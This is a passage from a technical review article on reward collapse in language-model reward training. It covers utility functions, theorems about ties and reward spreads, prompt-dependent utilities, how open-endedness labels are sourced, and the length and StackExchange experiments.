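The utility −1/z needs another method because, with s = 1, every distribution on the interval has infinite expected energy, so comparing expected energies cannot identify the best one. *Addendum to Minimal Riesz energy point configurations for rectifiable d-dimensional manifolds* instead uses scaling and self-similarity to show that minimum-energy points become uniform whenever s is at least the dimension of the space, which for a line means s = 1 or more. The limit is therefore uniform for both −1/z and −1/z².

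The change at s = 1 comes from the balance between near and distant charges. If n charges are about 1/n apart, the charge k places away contributes an energy of about (n/k)^s. For s below 1, distant charges contribute a substantial share of the total energy however large n is, and their combined push crowds charges towards the ends. At s = 1, the contributions add up to n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows like n log n, while the distant half of the wire contributes only about n. Near neighbours therefore dominate eventually, but only by a factor of about log n.

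The spread therefore becomes uniform only slowly as charges are added. Amore and Jacobo computed the best positions for up to 2,000 charges with the inverse-square force and found that the charges were still sparser in the middle of the wire than near its ends. A reward model ranks far fewer responses. With eight responses under −1/z, the gaps between neighbouring rewards range from 0.12 at the ends to 0.16 in the middle, while even spacing would make them all 0.14.

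### Ties at the top and bottom

Log-sigmoid utilities behave differently from the power families because their slope is finite at a gap of zero. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* proves that a fixed share of responses then ties exactly at each end:

If U is strictly increasing and concave, with a finite slope U′(0) and a positive slope U′(1), then in the limit of many responses, at least a fraction U′(1)/(U′(0) + U′(1)) of the rewards equal 1, and at least the same fraction equal 0.

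The proof considers raising the reward of the k-th response slightly. This narrows its gaps with the k − 1 responses above it. Because U is concave, its slope is never greater than U′(0), so S falls at a rate of at most (k − 1)U′(0). It also widens the gaps with the n − k responses below, where the slope is never less than U′(1), so S rises at a rate of at least (n − k)U′(1). If

(k − 1)U′(0) < (n − k)U′(1),

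raising the reward always increases S, and the k-th reward must be 1. For large n, the condition holds for every k up to a share U′(1)/(U′(0) + U′(1)) of the ranking. Symmetry puts the same share at 0.

For the log-sigmoid utility, U′(0) = c/2 and U′(1) = c/(1 + exp(c)), so the bound is

2/(3 + exp(c)).

The theorem's lower bound on the share of rewards at each end is 35% for c = 1 and 3.5% for c = 4. Solving the constant-expected-utility condition numerically gives about 38% and about 20%, so the bound is close for c = 1 but far too low for c = 4. It is weak for larger c because it uses the slope U′(1) for every gap below the k-th response, although most of those gaps are much narrower than 1 and have steeper slopes. With eight responses and c = 4, the theorem guarantees only that the best response gets a reward of 1, but two responses do.

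At c = 4, the remaining 60% of rewards in the limit spread fairly evenly between the two ends, and the standard deviation is about 0.38. At c = 1 it is about 0.46, the same as for z^0.8, but z^0.8 produces no exact ties. Its slope is infinite at a gap of zero, so separating any two tied rewards by a small enough amount raises the total utility. With eight responses, though, the second reward under z^0.8 is only about 0.00003 below the first.

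The scale c in the log-sigmoid utility controls how evenly the rewards are spread between 0 and 1. As c approaches zero, the utility's slope becomes nearly constant over the range of possible reward gaps, so half the rewards approach 0 and the other half approach 1. At c = 10, four responses get almost evenly spaced rewards of about 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

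## How do prompt-dependent utility functions work, and what can they not do?

A fully fitted reward model takes the spread of its rewards from the utility function, so a developer who wants different spreads for different prompts can use different utility functions. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* proposes to maximise

the sum of Uₓ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all prompts x and all pairs of responses to x with i < j,

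where Uₓ is the utility function chosen for prompt x. The procedure has four steps.

1. Label each prompt in the dataset by how open-ended it is.
2. Choose its utility function: U(z) = z for a closed-ended prompt, U(z) = −1/z for an open-ended one, and the log-sigmoid utility for a prompt with elements of both.
3. Apply Uₓ to the reward gap of every pair in the prompt's ranking and add up the results.
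4. Train the network as usual to maximise the total over all prompts, keeping rewards between 0 and 1.

With prompt-dependent utility functions and eight responses per prompt, a fully fitted network gives four responses a reward of 1 and four a reward of 0 on closed-ended prompts, and gives nearly evenly spaced rewards on open-ended ones.

The labels affect only the training objective. The trained reward model receives just a prompt and a response, so for a new prompt it must infer the appropriate spread of rewards from the text. The collapse theory covers the prompts in the training data and gives no guarantee for others.

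The method could also use a continuous label instead of three types. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* leaves open how the power γ should depend on the label, but its two power families fit together in a way that suggests an answer. Let s run from −1 for the most open-ended prompts to 1 for the most closed-ended, and use

U(z) = (zˢ − 1)/s,

with log z at s = 0. This gives the same rewards as −1/z at s = −1 and as z at s = 1. With many responses, the standard deviation of the rewards is 1/(2√(2 − s)), which rises steadily from 0.29 to 0.50 as s increases. A developer who wanted a standard deviation of σ could therefore set s = 2 − 1/(4σ²). For σ = 0.4 this is about 0.44.

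The scale is uneven for short rankings. With eight responses, moving s from −1 to 0 changes each reward by at most about 0.07, while moving it from 0 to 1 changes some rewards by 0.40. Labels therefore need to be more precise for more closed-ended prompts. The formula also needs a value of σ for each prompt, which the ranking cannot supply.

### Where the labels could come from

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to prompt-dependent utility functions in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, where they propose a different way to vary reward gaps. The first is that the developer must know each prompt's type before training, and labeling the prompts takes extra work.

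*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* suggests three sources of labels: human annotators who rate open-endedness on a scale from −1 to 1, a language model acting as judge, and the diversity of a language model's responses when it is given the same prompt many times.

Having people label the prompts need not add much work, because a labeler who ranks four to nine responses has already read the prompt. Some datasets also sort their prompts into categories, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and a category such as "brainstorming" or "closed question answering" already provides most of the information that a three-way label would.

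A language model can do the same job more cheaply, and at least two groups have tried this. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) used GPT-4 to sort queries into open-ended and closed-ended, citing the reward-collapse work for the distinction. For example, "How can I make a good first impression?" is open-ended, and "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" is closed-ended. They checked 100 of GPT-4's labels by hand and agreed with about 83% of them.

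Kim and Seo then used the labels to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The reward formula favoured long, relevant answers without repetition on open-ended queries, and answers close to a reference answer on closed-ended ones. As training raised this reward, the score from a strong separate reward model also rose, and more consistently than under formulas that treated all queries alike. The labels were therefore useful despite some errors. But Kim and Seo wrote their reward formulas by hand and did not train a reward model on rankings, so their experiment supports the labelling step but does not test the choice of utility function.

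A rough calculation for eight responses shows how much wrong labels matter. It assumes that the two-level rewards are right for closed-ended prompts and the rewards from −1/z are right for open-ended ones. A wrong label then produces an error of about 0.53, measured as the sum of squared differences between the two lists of rewards. If 17% of labels are wrong in each direction, the average error is 0.09 per prompt. Using the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4 for every prompt, which requires no labels, gives an error of about 0.04 on open-ended prompts and 0.40 on closed-ended ones. Labels of this quality would therefore make the rewards for open-ended prompts worse on average and those for closed-ended prompts much better. They reduce the overall error only if at least about one prompt in seven is closed-ended.

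Results from a larger set of queries suggest that many datasets would pass that threshold. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort short English queries that real users had sent to chatbots. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817, about a quarter of the total, as closed-ended. The researchers then showed 100 of the open-ended queries to three people each, and the majority agreed with GPT-4o's label on 89% of them. Nobody reviewed a sample of the queries labelled closed-ended, so the check does not show how many of those were mislabelled.

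Degrees of open-endedness are much harder to label than the two types. The same annotators estimated how many reasonable answers each query had. About 35% of their judgments were "more than 20" and 19% were "fewer than 3", and they often disagreed about the same query. For one query, one annotator chose "fewer than 3" and the other two chose "more than 20". Jiang and colleagues concluded that assigning a definite level to each query is inherently difficult. A continuous label would need to average many such ratings, so the cost of labeling would no longer be trivial.

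The diversity of sampled responses is the weakest of the three sources, although it needs no judge. Jiang and colleagues measured similarity by turning each response into a vector (an embedding) and comparing the vectors, so that values near 1 mean nearly the same content. Across 42 language models, the average similarity was 0.800 for queries that at least one annotator thought had more than 20 answers, and 0.837 for the rest. With so small a difference, similarity would be a poor way to sort individual prompts unless it varied very little within each group.

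Part of the problem is that responses can score as similar even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, since answers to one prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. A developer could count distinct ideas instead, but language models may not produce many. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to label what each response compared time to. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. The effective number of metaphors, a count that gives rare ones little weight, was 1.86, which makes a plainly creative request look almost closed-ended.

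Conversely, a factual question can look open-ended if the language model does not know the answer. For example, a model that does not know the capital of New Zealand may answer Wellington, Auckland and Sydney in turn. The diversity of responses depends on the language model's habits and knowledge as well as on the prompt.

### The utilities used in practice

Neither log z nor −1/z can be used directly in training, because the network orders many pairs wrongly at first and so produces negative gaps. The logarithm is undefined for these gaps. The function −1/z is defined, but its value is higher for a negative gap than for any correctly ordered pair. At a gap of −0.1, for example, it equals 10, so training would reward the mistake.

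*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* therefore uses log(z + 0.1) and −1/(z + 0.1) when z is positive, and a straight line of slope 1 when z is negative. Both functions now increase everywhere. Their slopes are:

| Utility | Slope just below a gap of 0 | Slope just above 0 | Slope at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(z + 0.1), extended by a line | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| −1/(z + 0.1), extended by a line | 1 | 100 | 0.83 |

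The implemented functions are not concave at zero, although the theory assumes concavity throughout. Their slope jumps from 1 to 10 or 100 as the gap passes zero, and a concave function's slope can never rise.

The jump does not change which rewards are best. As long as U is increasing, the best rewards never contradict the ranking, because swapping two misordered rewards would increase the objective. All gaps at the maximum are therefore zero or positive. Both functions are strictly concave in that range, so the solution is unique and symmetric.

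It does change how training gets there. Under −1/(z + 0.1), a pair in the right order with a gap of 0.01 produces a gradient about 80 times as large as a pair in the wrong order with the same gap. Training therefore pushes harder to separate responses that are barely in the right order than to correct those in the wrong order. For negative gaps, a line of slope 10 for the logarithm, or 100 for −1/(z + 0.1), would remove the jump in slope at zero and restore concavity.

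Steep slopes also give some types of prompt more influence on training than others. Early in training, most gaps are close to zero, so a correctly ordered pair from an open-ended prompt can push its rewards apart nearly 100 times as strongly as a pair from a closed-ended prompt, where the slope is always 1. This doesn't change the final rewards in a network that can fit everything, because every prompt's term reaches its own maximum. Before then, or in a smaller network, the open-ended prompts have far more influence on the shared weights. Multiplying −1/(z + 0.1) by a small constant would correct this without changing the best rewards.

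The exact utilities have an infinite slope at zero, so they never produce ties and their rewards approach Beta distributions. Adding 0.1 makes the slope finite, so the result about ties applies. With many responses, at least 8.3% of the rewards equal 0 and at least 8.3% equal 1 under log(z + 0.1). Under −1/(z + 0.1), each share is at least 0.8%. A Beta distribution has no share of rewards at exactly 0 or 1, so the Beta limits hold only approximately for the implemented functions.

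For short rankings, the differences are mostly small, with one exception. These are the four highest rewards for eight responses, computed numerically; the other four follow by symmetry.

| Utility | Best four of eight |
|---|---|
| −1/z | 1, 0.88, 0.73, 0.58 |
| −1/(z + 0.1) | 1, 0.91, 0.76, 0.59 |
| log z | 1, 0.94, 0.80, 0.60 |
| log(z + 0.1) | 1, 1, 0.85, 0.63 |

Under log(z + 0.1) the best two responses tie, as they do under the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4.

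### Spreads that no choice of utility can produce

Prompt-dependent utility functions replace the single shared reward distribution with one for each type of prompt. The collapse argument still applies within each type, so all open-ended prompts with eight responses get the same eight rewards, whether the responses differ greatly in quality or hardly at all. Labeling prompts on a continuous scale would create more distributions, but each would still depend only on the label and the number of responses.

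These distributions are also all symmetric, which is a serious limitation for the closed-ended prompts that motivated the method. With U(z) = z, the objective for one prompt has a simple meaning when the rewards are all 1 or 0. Each pair with a 1 above a 0 adds one and all other pairs add nothing. If the top k of n responses get 1, the total is

k × (n − k),

which is largest when k is half of n. Training therefore puts the boundary in the middle of the ranking, wherever the right answers stop.

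Three of the eight answers about New Zealand's capital correctly name Wellington. A fully fitted reward model gives each of them a reward of 1, but it gives the same reward to the fourth answer, "Auckland, I think". If only one answer had been right, three wrong ones would have received a reward of 1.

For such prompts, the closed-ended utility can produce rewards further from the ideal than the ordinary utility does. The table compares each utility's rewards for eight responses with the ideal rewards of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. The cases of five, six and seven right answers mirror those of three, two and one.

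| Right answers among eight | k × (n − k) | Squared error, U(z) = z | Squared error, log-sigmoid, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

By squared error, U(z) = z is better only when exactly half of the answers are right. But squared error favors hedged rewards such as 0.6. By total absolute error, the two utilities tie when one or two answers are right, and U(z) = z does better with three or four. On either measure, its advantage is clearest for an even split, but most sets of answers are not evenly split. If a language model answers a question correctly half the time, and its answers are independent, only 27% of sets of eight contain exactly four right answers. If it is correct nine times in ten, fewer than 1% do.

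One partial consolation is that the pressure is weakest near the middle of the ranking. With eight responses, S under U(z) = z equals

7r₁ + 5r₂ + 3r₃ + r₄ − r₅ − 3r₆ − 5r₇ − 7r₈.

Giving "Auckland, I think" its proper reward of 0 lowers the total utility by only 1 from its maximum of 16. A network that stops somewhat short of the maximum could reward all eight answers correctly when three of them are right, but it would have little chance of doing so when only one is.

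With an odd number of responses, the middle reward drops out of this sum. For five responses, S is 4r₁ + 2r₂ − 2r₄ − 4r₅, so the third response can receive any reward without affecting the objective. Its reward then depends on the network's starting weights and what the network learned on other prompts. That reward could be sensible, since similar wording could influence it, but the training objective does not ensure this.

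If an open-ended prompt has eight responses that are all about equally good, their rewards should also be nearly equal, but no increasing utility function can produce that result. Under every utility considered here, the top-ranked response gets 1 and the bottom-ranked response gets 0. The −1/z utility spaces the others out between them, so a labeler's near-arbitrary ranking still produces the widest possible difference between first and last.

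Prompts with several similarly good responses appear to be common. Jiang and colleagues collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts and 25 human ratings of each response. Different people often preferred different responses, yet the average ratings were often similar. The researchers also tested six highly ranked reward models and found that the models' scores agreed less well with human ratings among responses of similar quality. Some of that drop would occur with any scorer, because correlations tend to be weaker when responses vary less in quality. Still, they consider it a fault that reward models give equally good responses different scores, and a reward model that fully maximized its training objective with −1/z would do this by design.

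The choice of utility function gives limited control over the shape of the spread as well as its width. Four responses get rewards of 1, 1 − a, a and 0, with U′(a) = U′(1 − a) + U′(1 − 2a) unless they tie in pairs. If a were larger than 1/3, the middle gap, 1 − 2a, would be narrower than a. A concave function is at least as steep at narrower gaps, so U′(1 − 2a) alone would be at least as large as U′(a), and the right side would exceed the left. So a is never above 1/3, and the second of four responses gets at least 2/3 under any increasing, strictly concave utility. One excellent story, two mediocre ones and one terrible one might deserve 1, 0.55, 0.45 and 0, but no such utility can produce these rewards, even though they are symmetric and run from 1 to 0.

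This narrow range means that the choice of utility often matters little for short rankings. With four responses, labelling a prompt open-ended only lowers the second reward from 0.70 (under the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4) to 0.69 (under −1/(z + 0.1)). With three responses, all strictly concave utilities give the same rewards. With two, U(z) = z gives those rewards as well, so the remedy has no effect on the final rewards for datasets that record one preferred and one rejected response per prompt.

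### Prompts that are partly open-ended

The second objection from Hong and colleagues is that the method may fail on complex questions with both open and closed aspects. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of New Zealand and suggestions for spending a day there. An answer that names Auckland should score far below every answer that names Wellington, while the scores of the Wellington answers should vary gradually with the quality of their suggestions.

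*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* answers both objections. Automatic labelling reduces the work of finding prompt types in advance, and the log-sigmoid utility is meant for prompts that are neither fully open nor fully closed. Relying on automatic labelling is reasonable for a two-way label, given the agreement rates that Kim and Seo and Jiang and colleagues found.

The second is weaker, because an intermediate spread is not the same as a mixture of the two kinds. With eight responses and c = 4, no two neighbouring log-sigmoid rewards are more than about 0.2 apart. The rewards for the New Zealand question should have one wide gap where the correct answers end, with narrower gaps on either side. The position of the wide gap depends on which eight responses the labeler ranked, but a label attached to the prompt doesn't change with the responses.

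## What did the experiments find?

The collapse argument gives the rewards that a perfectly fitted network must produce, but it can't show whether ordinary training gets close to them. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* reports two experiments that test this, one on artificial rankings in which the true reward of every response is known and the other on answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

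### Ranking answers by length

Human rankings don't reveal the correct rewards, so Song and colleagues used word count as the true reward and always ranked longer responses higher. They took questions from LongForm, a dataset of questions with long answers, and truncated each answer to eight different lengths, so the responses to a question differed only in length.

Song and colleagues used different distributions of response length to represent the two types of prompt. For open-ended prompts, lengths were spread almost evenly from 10 to 80 words. For closed-ended prompts, most were close to either 30 or 60 words. The researchers assigned each question to a type at random, so its subject didn't indicate the type, and added a phrase to the prompt that did.

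The training set had 8,192 questions and the test set had 16. Each question gave 28 pairs, so training used 229,376 pairs. The reward model was DeBERTa V3 base, a Microsoft language model with fewer than 200 million parameters, and a sigmoid at its output kept rewards between 0 and 1. Training lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly one epoch (one pass through the data), so each step processed about eight questions.

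Song and colleagues compared five training objectives. Four applied one utility function to every prompt: z, log z, −1/z or the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4. The fifth was prompt-dependent, with z for closed-ended prompts and −1/z for open-ended ones. (For log z and −1/z they used the versions adapted to negative gaps.)

Under each of the four fixed utility functions, open-ended and closed-ended prompts had nearly the same reward distribution, on both training and test questions. With U(z) = z, the network split its rewards into high and low even where the lengths were evenly spread. With −1/z, it spread its rewards fairly evenly even where the lengths fell into two clusters. The shape of the reward distribution followed the utility function rather than the true rewards, as the theory predicts.

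With the log-sigmoid utility, the top two responses received almost the same reward, and so did the bottom two. In the exact solution for eight responses, the top two tie and so do the bottom two. Song and colleagues present the near-ties in their experiment as confirmation of their theorem about ties, but the theorem's bound is too weak to predict any tie among eight responses at c = 4. The match with the exact solution is better evidence because that solution specifies how many responses tie.

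It also suggests that training came fairly close to the objective's maximum. At the exact solution, raising the second response's reward would increase the objective only about an eighth as fast as raising the first's, so the second reward should approach 1 much more slowly. If training had stopped far short of the maximum, the two rewards would probably still differ visibly.

As intended, the prompt-dependent objective produced rewards that were more evenly spread for open-ended prompts and more sharply divided for closed-ended ones, again on both training and test questions.

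### Why one epoch was enough

Memorisation probably does not explain the collapse in this experiment, because the network was trained on each ranking only about once and the same pattern appeared on questions outside the training set. The network also did not meet the sufficient condition for fitting arbitrary rankings, since the final layer of DeBERTa V3 base has 768 features, far fewer than the 65,536 responses in the training set.

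More likely, the network learned to infer each response's rank from its text. A reward model scores each response without access to the others, so it generally can't determine whether a response ranked first or fourth. In this dataset, however, all prompts of the same type had a similar pattern of response lengths. An 80-word answer to an open-ended prompt would nearly always rank first, and a 60-word answer about third. On a closed-ended prompt, an answer slightly longer than 60 words would rank near the top. Word count and the phrase announcing the prompt type were together almost enough to determine the rank, and the network could convert that rank into the shared reward.

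The training objective strongly encourages the network to distinguish responses of similar length. If a prompt has four responses near 60 words and four near 30, giving the longer four a reward of 1 and the shorter four a reward of 0 leaves the prompt's term in the objective about 2.9 below its maximum, under the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4. The network can recover most of that gap by learning to notice differences of a few words.

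The experiment shows that the objective can produce collapse early in training, without repeated data, when rank is easy to infer from the text. It gives less reason to expect the same with human rankings. The quality of a short story is harder to detect than its length. The best of eight stories in one ranking may also be worse than the fifth best in another, so a network that hadn't memorised the rankings could not infer a story's rank from its quality alone.

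### How strong is the evidence for the remedy?

The remedy's task was also made easier by the phrase stating each prompt's type. At test time, the network only had to recognise one of two fixed phrases to select the reward distribution. Real prompts have no such phrase, so the network would have to infer the type from the question itself. That may often be easy, as with a question about a capital city, but the experiment did not test it.

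Sixteen test questions are enough to detect a large average difference between the types, but too few to estimate how often the pattern fails. Even if all 16 had shown the expected pattern, the true failure rate among similar questions could be as high as about 17%, at the 95% confidence level. With random assignment, each type would have only about eight questions.

Whether the prompt-dependent rewards count as a success also depends on the measure. They have the right shape, but their relative spreads are wrong if word count is the true reward. On open-ended prompts, the eight lengths are spaced evenly from 10 to 80 words and have a standard deviation of about 23 words. On closed-ended prompts, four lengths are 30 words and four are 60, so the standard deviation is 15. The true rewards therefore vary about 1.5 times as much on open-ended prompts as on closed-ended ones. Fully fitted prompt-dependent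 rewards vary less on open-ended prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.50 on closed-ended ones. A single shared distribution gives both kinds of prompt the same spread, which is closer to the true ratio.

This matters less if the two clusters only stand in for right and wrong answers, whose rewards should differ as much as possible. Song and colleagues designed the experiment to compare shapes, and the remedy clearly did better on shape. But the size of reward gaps affects the later training of a language model. They did not train a language model on any of the rewards, so the experiment provides no evidence that the prompt-dependent objective leads to better answers.

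They also did not report a comparison with early stopping, which means ending training before the rewards converge. They present prompt-dependent utilities as the better option, and there is a reasonable argument for this, since early stopping requires a developer to choose the right moment and leaves the objective unchanged. The length experiment would have been a good test of the claim, because the true rewards are known at every step. Early stopping might have performed well there, because a reward that rose linearly with word count would match the true rewards for both types of prompt, up to a choice of scale. A network that had learned that longer answers are better, but not yet how to separate answers within a cluster, could produce rewards close to that line.

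A fair test would measure how well reward gaps match the differences in word count, both for the prompt-dependent network and for log-sigmoid checkpoints saved at many points during training. If some early log-sigmoid checkpoint did as well as the prompt-dependent network, the remedy's remaining advantage would be that it needs no stopping rule.

### StackExchange answers

The October 2025 revision adds a second experiment to the May 2023 version. It uses answers that people wrote on StackExchange instead of artificial lengths. These answers already come with a measure of preference. *StackLlama*, a guide to RLHF, explains that each answer has a number of upvotes and that one may be labeled as accepted.

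Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 128 prompts with five responses each. The five responses to each prompt form 10 pairs, so the dataset had 1,280 pairs. With 20 pairs in each batch, one epoch took 64 updates, and all 10 epochs took 640.

| | Length experiment | StackExchange experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | DeBERTa V3 base | GPT-Neo-1.3B |
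| Training prompts | 8,192 | 128 |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 5 |
| Pairs | 229,376 | 1,280 |
| Epochs | about 1 | 10 |
| Updates | about 1,000 | 640 |

The figure for this run shows the reward distributions of different prompts converging as training continues. Word count no longer determines the ranking here, and the answers differ in content as well as length, so the result shows that collapse is not confined to artificial data.

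The conditions, however, were unusually favourable to collapse. The dataset contained only 640 responses, fewer than the 2,048 features in the final layer of GPT-Neo-1.3B. Having more features than responses is the main requirement in the paper's sufficient condition for fitting any set of rankings, so training could in principle produce the same rewards for every prompt by adjusting the last layer alone. The network also trained on the same pairs ten times, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise them.

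Developers often avoid such repetition. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes reward models as so prone to memorising their data that performance collapsed on a second epoch. The developers therefore limited the first stage of reward-model training to one epoch on about 4 million samples. This "collapse" was a loss of performance, not a convergence of reward distributions. Even *IdeaReward* (2026), a small specialist project that trained models to score research ideas, used 19,670 pairs for a single epoch, about 15 times as many pairs as the StackExchange run. With 256 pairs per batch, this took only about 77 updates.

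Neither experiment shows whether collapse arises under common training conditions. Testing that would require many naturally varied prompts, a realistic ranking and a single pass through the data, all in the same experiment. The length experiment has many prompts and little repetition, but its reward is artificial and easy to read from the text. The StackExchange experiment uses natural text, but with few prompts and much repetition.

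For five responses with rewards between 0 and 1, symmetry puts the middle reward at 0.5, and the predicted rewards under the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4 are about 1, 0.82, 0.50, 0.18 and 0. The distance between each prompt's rewards and these values would measure how far collapse had progressed. It would also show whether the rewards were converging to the predicted distribution or only becoming more alike across prompts.

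### Independent replication

No independent replication of either experiment is known as of December 2026. Lee and colleagues observed a "reward collapse", but this is not a replication because they measured a language model's accuracy and output length during reinforcement learning.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied a related problem that arises when a developer uses rewards to select the best responses from a pool covering many prompts. The selection depends on each prompt's average reward, which training on rankings does not fix. They trained reward models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on groups of four human-rated responses, with and without a term that matched each prompt's average reward to its average rating.

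On 1,123 held-out prompts, the larger model trained with this term selected responses rated 0.118 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by the same model trained without it. But the model without the term correctly ordered 76.1% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 75.3% for the model with it. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, therefore did not reflect the difference in the ratings of the selected responses.

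These results neither confirm nor contradict reward collapse, which concerns the gaps between the rewards for responses to one prompt, not each prompt's average reward. But the design would suit a replication of the length experiment. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained each version five times from different random seeds, kept the data order matched between versions, and used about 70 times as many test prompts as the length experiment. That experiment is small enough to repeat in the same way, and a replication could remove the phrase that indicates each prompt's type or vary the number of long answers on closed-ended prompts.

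## Does reward collapse occur in ordinary reward-model training?

Ordinary training probably doesn't produce complete collapse, although some of its causes remain. Most developers train on pairs instead of long rankings, put no limits on the rewards, use noisy labels, and stop after one or two passes through the data. Each practice departs from the conditions under which *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* proves that every prompt gets the same rewards, but only some of these practices make collapse less likely.

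### Two responses per prompt

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* notes that public preference datasets in 2023 usually had a single pair of responses per prompt. Pairs are still the norm. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes them as the canonical form of training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million pairs.

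When each prompt has two responses and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fully fitted network gives the preferred response 1 and the other 0. Collapse then means that every pair in the dataset has the same reward gap. If the prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand, "Wellington" gets a reward 1 higher than "Auckland". If the prompt asks for a story, the preferred story also gets a reward 1 higher than the other, even if the labeler liked them almost equally. With the log-sigmoid utility at c = 4, the model assigns both preferences a probability of 98%.

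This form of collapse would be easy to detect. A histogram of the gaps on the training pairs would show a single spike in a collapsed model and a broad range in one that had learned how strong the preferences are.

The shared rewards also depend on which pairs a dataset includes. If it compares one chosen response with three rejected ones, but never the rejected ones with each other, the fully fitted rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A full ranking of the same four responses gives 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. For a question with one right answer, leaving out the three comparisons between wrong answers produces the rewards a developer would want.

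### Rewards without limits

The usual reward model has unbounded rewards, unlike the one in the length experiment, so no finite rewards maximize its log-sigmoid objective. But training still moves the rewards in a definite direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this direction for linear models. They considered data that a model can classify without error, and showed that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are

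ŵ × log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution: of all weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, it has the smallest sum of squares.

To apply this to rankings, treat each response's reward as a separate weight that training can set freely. The margin of a pair is then its reward gap, so ŵ is the set of rewards with the smallest sum of squares in which every gap is at least 1. No reward belongs to two prompts, so the problem splits into one small problem per prompt. An identity gives the answer:

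n × the sum of rᵢ² = the sum of (rᵢ − rⱼ)² over all pairs + (the sum of rᵢ)².

The rewards of two responses k places apart in the ranking must differ by at least k, since k gaps of at least 1 lie between them. The right side is therefore smallest when every such pair of rewards differs by exactly k and all the rewards add up to zero. For four responses, this gives rewards of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

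If every reward is an unbounded free parameter, gradient descent on the log-sigmoid objective moves each prompt's rewards towards equal spacing, and the gap between adjacent rewards grows logarithmically with training time.

So removing the limits changes the form of the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Prompts with equally long rankings still get the same rewards. If the rankings differ in length, the step between adjacent rewards is still the same but the total range differs, so nine responses span eight steps and two responses span one.

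The spacing is equal only in proportion. A further result by Soudry and colleagues about the remainder implies that the gap between the k-th response and the next is approximately

log(2ηt/(k(n − k))),

where η is the size of each gradient step. With eight responses, the gap at either end of the ranking stays about 0.83 wider than the gap in the middle, however long training lasts. The difference matters less and less as both gaps grow, but they grow slowly. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

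In this model, different prompts can get the same set of rewards early in training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows that if all rewards start equal, one gradient step makes each reward proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. In a ranking of eight, those differences are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, which are equally spaced. Prompts with rankings of the same length then have matching rewards for the rest of training, so stopping early would not make their rewards differ.

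The model's main simplification is that it ignores a real network's shared weights. If only the final layer is trained, the theorem applies to that layer's weights instead of to separate rewards, and the gaps between rewards can differ. Two nearly identical sentences about Wellington have similar features, so separating their rewards by 1 takes large weights. The same weights may separate the rewards for "Wellington" and "Auckland" by much more.

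With one pair per prompt, the reward gaps become equal again if the feature differences between the two responses point in unrelated directions for different prompts. That requires at least as many features as pairs, so it cannot happen with 26 million pairs and a final layer of a few thousand features. The StackExchange run had more features than responses, so it was far closer to the free-parameter case.

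Training all the layers makes the outcome harder to predict. According to *Position* (2026), theorists have extended the maximum-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In experiments on small image classifiers, margins also kept growing after the classifiers began to fit the data. But transformers are generally not homogeneous. Song and colleagues also used Adam in the length experiment, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the direction in which the weights grow.

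### Noisy and repeated comparisons

The collapse argument assumes one ranking per prompt. When many people compare the same two responses, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is finite and reflects the share who prefer each response. The same holds for longer lists if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Zhu and colleagues cite a standard theorem that the best-fitting rewards converge to the true ones, up to a constant shift, as the number of comparisons grows. Limiting the rewards to a fixed range doesn't prevent this if the range is wide enough to represent the strongest preference.

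Repeated labels would also solve the New Zealand problem. Suppose labelers always prefer the three answers that name Wellington to the five that don't, and choose at random between two right or two wrong answers. The log-sigmoid objective then gives the right answers 1 and the wrong ones 0. U(z) = z does the same, although with a single ranking it puts the boundary between the 1s and 0s in the middle of the ranking. No one has to label the prompt as closed-ended, because the disagreement between labelers shows which answers are equally good.

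It can take many labels to see such disagreement. If 73% of people prefer one response, five labels will all agree about 21% of the time, and ten labels about 4% of the time. If 98% prefer it, ten labels will all agree about 82% of the time. Whenever all labels agree, the best-fitting gap is unlimited, as it is with one label.

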